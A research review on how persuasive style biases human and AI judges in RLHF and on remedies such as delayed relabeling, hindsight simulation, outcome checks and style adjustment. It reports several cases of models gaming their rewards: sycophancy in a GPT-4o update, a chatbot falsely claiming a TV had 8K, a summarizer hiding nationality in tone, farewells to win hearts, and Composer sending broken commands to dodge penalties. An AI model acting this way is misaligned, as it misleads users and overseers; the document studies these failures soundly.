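Changing the order of the work did help. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given. This method also worked as a training reward, but it needs a judge that can solve the problems, and this one could solve about 93% of the test problems. The same order might help people by giving them the settled view that Wu's participants seemed to lack, but Zhou tested it only on AI models.

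### How much style still sways AI judges

Zhou's judges were small, but presentation also affects the best current models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They changed details that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt twice. Swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, compared with 21 and 37 for two older judges, but reactions to emotional tone and invented citations had not weakened.

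On questions with a definite answer, the 2026 judges originally picked the clearer of two correct answers 94–98% of the time. This fell to 77–84% across the tests that added padding or an emotional tone. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, which would justify part of the change.

These effects do not always favor persuasive writing. The judges tended to mark an answer down for padding or an invented citation, so training against these judges might produce flat, brief prose instead of rhetoric. That would still be a labeling-time effect, since the verdict depends on something other than quality.

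Lukassen and colleagues also tested cheaper judges that return a probability without an explanation. Giving the better answer an emotional tone cut a typical judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A cue often moved the probability by more than 10 points without reversing the verdict. A developer who counted only reversed verdicts would miss these shifts, but they would still affect training that used the probability as a score.

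Other styles do win approval. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) added attractive formatting to the worse of two answers and removed it from the better one. This led Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to reverse 22% of the verdicts it had got right. Confident wording led it to reverse 6%. For one of the most robust reward models they tested, the figures were 20% and 6%. Persuasive language in math solutions had a smaller effect in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), raising the scores GPT-4o gave by up to 4.2% without making the solutions more correct.

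Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect because their errors are not independent, as the theory section explains. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that this lack of independence undermined majority voting. In Zhou's math experiment, an answer passed only if three judges from different companies all accepted it, but the share of wrong answers that passed still rose from 44% before training to 55% after.

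These experiments establish that a bias can enter the labels, and grow with training, in a system that has no memory from one item to the next. They don't show how strongly the same styles sway people, since an AI judge may react to a citation for reasons unrelated to human trust in authority.

### Which mistakes spread to new questions

A grader's mistaken verdict matters much more if it changes how the model answers other questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examines this in 814 training runs. Yue and Vance taught two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know," using graders that made different kinds of mistakes.

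When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Preferences about form, however, spread easily. In all eight runs with a grader that favored long answers, the model also gave longer answers to questions it had never seen.

Mistakes about a whole category spread furthest. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. Before training, one of the models could name 187 other capitals of this kind, none of them in the training questions. After training, it replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of them. When the researchers blocked that phrase, it got 94% of the refused ones right, so training had not removed this knowledge. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions,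 and refusals went from 5% to 90%.

If labels from people work the same way, an evaluator persuaded that Lucifer is a planet does little damage beyond that question, but a shared weakness for confident prose would affect answers on every subject. The comparison is inexact because these graders scored the answers directly, whereas RLHF uses a reward model designed to generalize from the labels. That generalization could spread an isolated mistake further, or thousands of better labels could outweigh it.

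The usual measurements would not have revealed the lost answers about capitals. Models trained with the strict judges refused about 26% of the new questions they could have answered, and so did models trained with a grader that rejected answers at random, but at the same rate as the judges. Training with the strict judges, however, concentrated the refusals in the categories those judges doubted most.

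## Delayed judgment as a test and a remedy

The best case for optimism requires only that persuaded evaluators eventually recover and that somebody asks them again. A developer could still collect labels immediately, ask for a second judgment on a sample of them a week later, and treat a consistent difference as a sign of persuasion. Because the first label doesn't change, it preserves what the evaluator thought under the output's influence, and the developer can compare it with the later judgment. If the influence fades quickly, the developer doesn't have to wait as long and the difference is larger.

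This argument is largely right about detection. Whether delay also corrects the labels depends on what the evaluator reviews the second time and how the developer uses the result.

### The problem with rereading

Few people could compare two answers a week later without a reminder of their content. The obvious reminder is to reread the answers, but this second exposure would bring the persuasive effect back to about its original size, or higher if the effects accumulate. In the Bradley-Terry example from the theory section, the worse answer would again win about 55% of the comparisons, and the developer would probably take the agreement between the immediate and delayed judgments as confirmation that the first ones were sound.

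One way around this is to remind people of the claims without the prose. For the question about Lucifer, an evaluator could see two bare statements (the name comes from Venus, or Lucifer is a planet) next to an encyclopedia entry. That would remove much of the effect of confident wording even without a wait. But somebody has to write the statements, and if an AI model does, it might favor the same answer again. The method also fails when the wording is part of what makes a response good, as in a letter of condolence.

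Some studies have asked people to rate the same outputs twice, though not to look for persuasion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of later tests. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much more stable after a substantial delay, but they were judging how similar two answers were, not which was better. Neither design could reveal persuasion that takes effect as soon as a rater reads an answer, because raters read the same answers both times, and such persuasion might even make their ratings more stable.

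The 68% is still a useful warning about noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A single change of mind is therefore weak evidence of persuasion, and an auditor has to look for a shift in one direction across many judgments. Existing data won't help much, because the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person.

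### Judging by simulated outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose giving evaluators evidence from outside the persuasive text. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulates what happens after a conversation, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a label.

In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the product details. Option A costs $1,860 and Option C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Option B costs $1,010 and has no specified resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the simulated customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

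The customer who believes the claim about B expects to be very happy with it. Liang and colleagues call this expectation the *foresight value*, and it uses the customer's own beliefs after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is the utility that a world model, meaning a model that predicts what will happen, expects from the same customer's decisions:

foresight value = expected utility, given the customer's beliefs about the world

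hindsight value = expected utility, given the world model's beliefs about the world

In both cases the conversation can affect what the customer buys. But the chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making B sound better, whereas it can raise the hindsight value only by getting the customer to make a better purchase. The conversation is not an input to the world model, so the chatbot's wording can't make the predictions for a given purchase more favorable, though those predictions may still be wrong.

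The separation is less complete in practice because the evaluator sees both the conversation and the outcome before giving feedback. Some of the labeling-time effect could therefore remain, particularly when the outcome is ambiguous.

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. If the evaluator sees N steps past the conversation, the probability of preferring one case to another lies within the range

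σ(β(ΔR ± ε)), where ε = γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Here ΔR is the difference in total reward, β sets how closely choices follow that difference, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ε is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With enough hindsight, the evaluator's choices come as close as desired to those of someone who could see the whole future.

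The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that later rewards count for less, and that evaluators choose according to the rewards they observe, with only random error. The last assumption excludes persuasion that changes how somebody values an outcome after seeing it. The result also depends heavily on the discounting. If a step is a day and γ is 0.9, a harm that arrives after a month has only 4% of its full weight, so the evaluator loses little by not seeing it. The bound covers only the part of the future that the evaluator doesn't see, so it doesn't account for errors in the simulation.

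### What happened in training

Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise shoppers, using a larger language model as both the customer and the judge. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1 in true utility, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying television A would score 0.77.

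With immediate feedback, one small chatbot reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18. When the researchers used the chatbot's own underlying model to simulate the outcomes, utility was still 0.12, which supports the claim that a simulation can help without being very accurate. They found a similar pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

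The labels came from a simulated judge, so the researchers compared its preferences with people's in ten scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten. This is encouraging, but the comparison tested immediate preferences between two shops, not reactions to outcomes.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of one of two trained chatbots. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

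| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The chatbots differed by more than a point in the second rating, so delaying judgment can reveal differences that immediate ratings miss.

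It did so without any real delay, though. The median participant finished the whole session in just under five minutes, which left little time for persuasion to fade. Buyers lowered their ratings because they learned that the product was wrong. Without that information, they might have kept believing the chatbot for as long as they owned the television. The study therefore shows that learning the outcome improves judgment, but it does not show whether waiting alone would. To test that, researchers would also need a group that waits and learns nothing new.

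People who bought nothing received no new information. If a chatbot wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, their second rating could not reflect it. Hindsight feedback of this kind may therefore be better at correcting overselling than at correcting excessive caution.

### A study with a real delay

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested delayed ratings in everyday use. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots. When they later opened an email on a similar subject, the extension asked whether they would change the rating. The study collected 71 pairs of ratings over two weeks, with an average of 44 hours between the first and second rating.

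Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a 5-point scale (p = 0.045), with participants lowering 32 of their trust ratings and raising 8. They also lowered 20 accuracy ratings and raised 3, but that change was not statistically significant. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

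The follow-up screen showed the original answer, so participants could reread it. Their trust fell anyway, which suggests that outside evidence can outweigh the effect of seeing the answer again. In interviews, participants said they had changed their minds because they tried the advice or checked it elsewhere, rather than because time had passed.

This evidence is weak. The p-value is just below 0.05 and is the lowest of five, the 71 pairs come from eight people, and more than two-thirds of the conversations concerned homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't rule out hindsight bias, where people who know how something turned out think they should have seen it coming. One participant said that the repeated surveys had encouraged a more critical attitude.

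### Outcomes that the model can influence

Training on outcomes, as Liang and colleagues propose, has its own drawback. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that if a model's reward depends on what happens later, the model may learn to make the later evaluation come out well.

They demonstrate this with simulated loan applications. One model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a second model approves or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The first model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone when its reward depended on the second model's decision. The outcomes looked good, but the model achieved them using a method the designers had ruled out.

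Similarly, in the television example, a shop that trained its chatbot on real return rates might get one that talks dissatisfied customers out of returning things. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the conversation out of the simulation, but a developer who uses real outcomes can't do that.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer to reward each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, without using the actual result. This makes the reward depend on foresight again, and they acknowledge that their method does not prevent a single answer from winning approval through flattery. The two methods have opposite weaknesses, so rewarding outcomes seems better for a single answer whose result the model can't affect, such as a factual claim or a product recommendation.

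Simulated outcomes also need a reliable simulator. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes models that began with accurate probabilities and then learned from comparisons of which outcome was more realistic. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that the reference distribution excluded. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. An RLHF-trained chat model may therefore be a poor choice of simulator unless somebody has checked its forecasts.

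### How many judgments reveal the effect

Suppose the worse answer wins 55% of immediate judgments and 47.5% of delayed ones, as in the theory section's example with 40% retention. A developer gives the comparison to two separate groups and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.55 · 0.45 + 0.475 · 0.525] / (0.55 − 0.475)² ≈ 693,

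or about 700 judgments. That is a small number next to the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical dataset.

If the persuasion had faded completely, the worse answer would win only about 43% of delayed judgments, and roughly 250 per group would be enough to detect the difference. If it never faded, the answer would win 55% of both immediate and delayed judgments, and there would be no difference to detect at any sample size. The labels would be equally wrong in all three cases, but the developer could discover the error only in the two where persuasion fades. Decay therefore helps auditors, which is the strongest point in the optimists' favor.

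The figure of 700 depends on generous assumptions. The developer doesn't know which answer is worse, so the test has to track something visible, such as whether the more confident answer loses support over time. The figure also depends on every comparison having the same bias. If only a fifth of them do, the average gap shrinks to 1.5 points, and each group needs about 17,000 judgments.

Forgetting can also produce a gap, because it pulls even a fully justified preference of 55% toward 50%, but it should not pull the preference below 50%. A delayed win rate reliably below 50% is therefore better evidence of persuasion than a decline alone, but establishing that 47.5% is below 50% takes about 3,100 delayed judgments. An easier check is to include pairs of equally plain answers. If support for the initial favorite falls just as much in those pairs, persuasion is probably not the cause.

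Asking the same people twice is more efficient in principle. If they switched sides as often as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, about 440 people judging one comparison twice would reveal the same gap. But some would remember their first choice and repeat it to be consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

### Why correcting a tenth of the labels is not enough

Now suppose the developer finds the gap and replaces a random tenth of the immediate labels with delayed ones. The worse answer's share of wins becomes

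0.9 · 55% + 0.1 · 47.5% = 54.25%.

A reward model that fits these labels still scores the worse answer higher, by 0.17 instead of 0.20. Even if the delayed labels were free of persuasion, the gap would shrink only to 0.15. The developer would have to replace two-thirds of the labels with delayed ones before the better answer scored higher.

The small delayed sample is much more valuable for measuring the bias than for replacing the immediate labels. The delayed labels alone favor the better answer, so a developer could discard the immediate labels for this kind of comparison and accept a smaller dataset, or keep all the labels and subtract the estimated bias. The worse answer scores 0.2 higher in the immediate judgments and 0.1 lower in the delayed ones, a difference of 0.3. Subtracting that difference from the worse answer's immediate lead restores the right order. With 700 judgments per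 group, though, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, so a sample just large enough to detect the bias gives only a rough estimate of how much to subtract.

Experiments on cleaning preference data have produced mixed evidence about how to handle suspect labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most consistent method removed every label that a majority of six reward models disagreed with. On one safety dataset, this raised the trained model's average score from 6.3 to 8.5, whereas reversing the same labels lowered it to 3.2. Many of the suspect pairs had vague prompts, so neither answer was very good, and some of the suspect labels were correct. Where the researchers varied the share of data removed, removing 20–30% generally worked best.

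*RLTHF* (2025) reports the opposite result for reversing labels. On both datasets, the researchers reversed the 20–25% of labels that conflicted with their model's predictions, and training on the new labels gave better results than training on the originals. The two studies identified suspect labels in different ways, which may explain the different results.

In both studies, models decided which labels looked wrong. If those models had learned from persuaded evaluators, this cleaning could remove random mistakes but leave the shared bias. The tests for *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) included a method that uses a small checked set of 256 or 512 pairs to reweight the rest. A developer would use delayed judgments in a similar way. But the researchers created the errors by swapping answers at random, and three language models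 did the checking, so the tests don't show whether reweighting can remove a consistent bias.

### What each remedy removes

Delay is only one of several ways to get a less biased judgment, and each of them removes a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh evaluators | Trust or taste built up by earlier outputs | The full effect of the output on the screen |
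| Experts without a time limit | Mistakes due to haste or ignorance | Persuasion that works on experts, and anything the output conceals |
| Outcome checks | Dependence on the output's wording | Outcomes that arrive late, that nobody can measure or that the model can influence |
| Delayed relabeling without rereading | The part of the effect that has faded | Lasting effects, and errors due to forgetting |
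| Retiring old labels | Errors in labels on earlier models' outputs | The same errors in the new labels |

Using new evaluators addresses the renewal claim but not the fixed-label claim, because a newcomer still has to read the output. New evaluators also bring different standards. In the labeling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 67% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30% and 25%. Only one annotator was new, but a developer comparing new and experienced evaluators could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of long exposure.

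Experts with plenty of time should catch many of the errors that evaluators with three minutes per passage missed, but they can't catch errors that don't show in the material they are given. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports that better judges were not enough to supervise AI agents with open-ended objectives. It suggests that the limit may be the information judges receive, because they usually read text written by a model. An expert who can run the program or look up the source is carrying out an outcome check.

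Outcome checks have the best recent evidence. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o with 2,302 people in the UK. About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) likewise found that, compared with AI designed to avoid a relationship with the user, AI designed to seek one improved people's mood during conversations but not their longer-term psychosocial health.

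People's behavior can also differ from their stated opinions immediately. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, yet neither kind of adviser changed how much they donated. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward something that had no detectable effect on donations.

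These outcomes are better suited to judging a model than to judging a single answer. A trial can compare the average well-being of people who used two different models, but one person's well-being after two weeks depends on too many other things to serve as a label. Outcome checks could inform a decision about releasing a model even where they can't replace ordinary labels. For a program or a factual claim, the outcome is specific enough to serve as a label too.

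Retiring old labels has the least direct evidence behind it. It makes sense if an earlier model was unusually persuasive or if evaluators have since learned to recognize its tricks. But replacements collected in the same way will contain the same bias. Hahm and colleagues came closest to testing this with their extra training rounds, but they kept the old labels.

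## Evidence from deployed systems and current training practice

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from volunteers, small models or simulated users. Companies rarely explain how feedback went wrong in a real product, but OpenAI did so twice for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

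OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the longer of the two accounts. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

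Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings get 20% of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the flattering answer loses by 0.14. If a second change also favors flattery by 0.5 and takes another 20% from the main signal, the flattering answer wins by 0.02. Tests of either change alone would not have revealed the problem.

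Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions.

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone called it too sycophantic, and managers approved it anyway because users came back to it more often. In both accounts, some staff had noticed a problem that did not show up in users' reactions.

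The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the correction does and does not show

The GPT‑4o case supports the fixed-label claim. People clicked a button soon after reading an answer, and OpenAI used their clicks as a reward in training, then released the resulting model in a product with 500 million weekly users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

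The episode also supports the optimists, since people noticed the problem and OpenAI reversed the change in less than a week. The expert testers objected even though they spend much of their time with the company's models, which suggests that heavy exposure doesn't always ruin people's judgment. They also knew the Model Spec well, which gave them an independent standard for judging the outputs.

But the correction came too quickly to be good evidence that people recover as persuasion fades. In three days, persuasion with a half-life of 22 days loses only about 9% of its strength, and even with a half-life of four days it loses only about 40%. The people who complained had probably never been won over, or had seen other people's examples. The feedback seems to have been protected by variety among users and the company's willingness to listen to those who objected.

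The Decoder notes that the restored version wasn't free of the problem either. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and were not complaining about it.

OpenAI made a more thorough correction in August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. People could see the worst of the flattery within days, but reducing the milder kind took more than three months and a specially designed measurement.

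OpenAI says the thumbs signal likely amplified the shift, but has not published how much it contributed. It also has not published any follow-up of the people who liked the new model in the trial, so we can't tell from this case whether a delayed judgment would have caught the problem before release.

### Hearts for a cheerful goodbye

Meta has published the kind of numbers that OpenAI left out. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart. About one message in a thousand got one. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying the weight on predicted hearts while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each version with real users on at least a million prompts.

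| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, and answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

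The experiment shows that a brief reaction to one message in a thousand can change a chatbot's overall manner. This isn't quite persuasion, because the original hearts may have been sincere and the model learned the wrong lesson from them, much as the models of Hahm and colleagues did from correct labels.

One reason the researchers chose hearts was that they correlated with a later outcome. If the share of a user's first-day messages that got hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Including behavior from days later could help guard against shallow approval, but a person who returns to a chatbot hasn't necessarily reconsidered its answers, and is about to read more of them. If The Decoder's account is right, users also returned more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Whether optimizing for long-term satisfaction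 guards against shallow approval therefore depends on how a company measures satisfaction.

### Style and length in public voting

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), the website whose data trained one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, also turns its visitors' votes into a ranking of chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model. In August 2024 its operators tried to work out how much of the ranking came from presentation. Their method, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds a term for style to the usual formula:

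P(A over B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ · z),

where β is a model's strength, z measures how much the two answers differ in length and formatting, and γ is how much voters respond to that difference. This is the formula from the theory section with γ · z in the place of δ, provided that length and formatting are no guide to quality.

Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual in such comparisons, an answer that is longer by that much would win 56% of the votes against an equally good one. That is half the push in the earlier worked example, where δ was 0.5. It was still enough to reorder the ranking:

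| Model | Overall rank, before and after adjustment | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |

The estimate may overstate bias. LMSYS points out that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so the adjustment may remove some credit a model deserves. But the adjustment covers only the features someone thought to measure. The first version ignored tone, and when Arena later added tone and emojis, it found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 both dropped in rank after the later adjustment. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the Llama entry "to optimize for human preference"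 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The effect appears on more than one website. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) longer than the alternative won 67% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are raw win rates, so they partly reflect which models write long answers. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought.

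Most people in Scale AI's data had little practice at voting. About 60% made three comparisons or fewer, and people who made fewer than 20 accounted for over 95% of the total. They may well have used chatbots often elsewhere, but the data suggest that style can sway a vote without weeks of repeated judging. This pattern fits the fixed-label claim better than the renewal claim.

Voters also don't seem to be learning to ignore style. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* analyzed votes up to July 2025 and found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. Because the voters keep changing, this is weak evidence about whether any one person learns, but training depends on the behavior of the whole group.

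Unlike delayed judgment, statistical adjustment needs no waiting, and it works just as well on effects that never fade. But it has to suit the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site went back to unadjusted scores for its search ranking in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

Adjusting a ranking also leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will still learn to prefer length. LMArena has published 140,000 conversations with counts of length and formatting, so a developer could include the same style term when fitting the reward model and leave it out when scoring new answers. That would remove the reward for length itself, but it would not address invented evidence in an answer of ordinary length.

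### How often developers collect feedback

Collecting human feedback weekly used to be normal. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their models with fresh human feedback about once a week, and in 2023 Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches.

Some companies now update their models much faster by using customers' behavior in place of paid labels. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. For its code-completion model, Tab, Cursor reported a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, which it called fast for the industry.

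At one round every five hours, a week could hold 33 rounds. A persuasive effect with a half-life of four days keeps 96% of its strength over five hours, so a regular user would hardly recover between versions. The renewal claim is therefore most likely to hold in this setting.

Frequent training rounds also give a company more chances to notice mistakes. Composer learned to send a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor discarded examples with broken commands instead of giving them a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The researchers fixed both problems. They argue that customers who are trying to get work done are hard to fool, so each attempt to cheat reveals a flaw in the training setup.

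That is partly convincing. People are unlikely to keep thinking well of code that fails, and one of Cursor's measures is whether an edit stays in the customer's code, which is closer to an outcome than to a first impression. But the flaws in the reward were Cursor's own, and more of the same feedback would have made both habits worse. The company caught the second one by monitoring how often the model made edits. A fast cycle helps correct errors when someone monitors a measure that the reward doesn't include, but otherwise it gives errors more rounds in which to grow.

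Cursor's product is unusually easy to measure, so its pace doesn't show how often the makers of general chatbots collect labels. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, each with new post-training, but the number of updates doesn't show how often it gathered new judgments. GPT-5 came closer to continuous feedback in one component, the router that chooses which model answers. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include people's preferences, their switches between models and measured correctness.

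### Whether old labels train new models

A momentary judgment can affect training for years if developers reuse the resulting label in later models. If a developer adds a batch of labels of the same size each round and keeps them all, a biased first batch still makes up half the data after two rounds and 20% after five.

Developers have good reasons to keep old labels, since labels cost money to collect and old ones often still work. In Meta's experiment, a single reward model trained on past hearts predicted how the rate of hearts would change across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. But the researchers had not trained any of those versions to win hearts. Such predictions are likely to get worse once a model starts exploiting the reward, which is when a developer most needs fresh judgments.

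It is hard to establish how common the practice is among the leading companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and states that Anthropic may train on chats that users report through the thumbs buttons. Some of the training data date from July 2026, the month of the model's release, and other datasets have earlier cut-off dates. The summary doesn't date the preference data separately, so they could be new, old or a mixture. The form for these summaries has no field for how often a company collects labels or how many it carries over from earlier models.

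OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all its later releases together, so unless OpenAI revises it, it can't show whether a particular release had fresh labels. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reports that other summaries are missing and that even the published ones are very difficult to find.

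These summaries contain too little detail to judge how much any of the models depends on old human approval. Companies could help a great deal by publishing the age of their preference data and the share that came from earlier models, which would reveal little about how they train.

### How much training still depends on approval

The weights on different rewards are equally hard to find. Meta's experiment is a rare exception, and all three of its rewards came from human judgments. Users supplied the hearts, and paid annotators supplied the labels behind the helpfulness and safety scores. OpenAI lists the kinds of signal it uses but not their proportions. It attributes some of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, so the choice of grader evidently still matters.

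Some training now includes checks that don't rely on anyone's approval. For GPT-5, OpenAI set up tasks that the model could not complete, for example by disabling a tool it needed, and rewarded it for admitting this. A developer who has disabled the tool knows that a claim of success is false, however persuasively it is worded. In tests with broken browsing tools, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier o3.

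Fact-checking is less exact but applies to more kinds of answers. To evaluate GPT-5, OpenAI gave an AI grader web access and had it look for factual errors in answers. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Wu's participants could probably have learned from such a grader that Lucifer is not a planet. But the grader is itself a language model, and language models have their own biases when they judge another model's prose.

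Written principles are another way to rely less on approval. A written rule stays the same when evaluators' attitudes drift, which is presumably part of its appeal. But a person or model still has to decide whether an answer follows the rule, usually by reading the answer. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI released the flattering update anyway. The rule became more effective once OpenAI turned it into a score and trained on that score.

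All of these methods work best where there is a fact to check or a rule to score against. Facts and rules are little help in deciding whether a reply to a lonely person was kind or merely pleasant. In Meta's test, the gains in hearts were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Even if automatic checks come to supply most of the training signal, the remaining human approval will probably be concentrated in conversations like these, where a wrong label is hardest to recognize.
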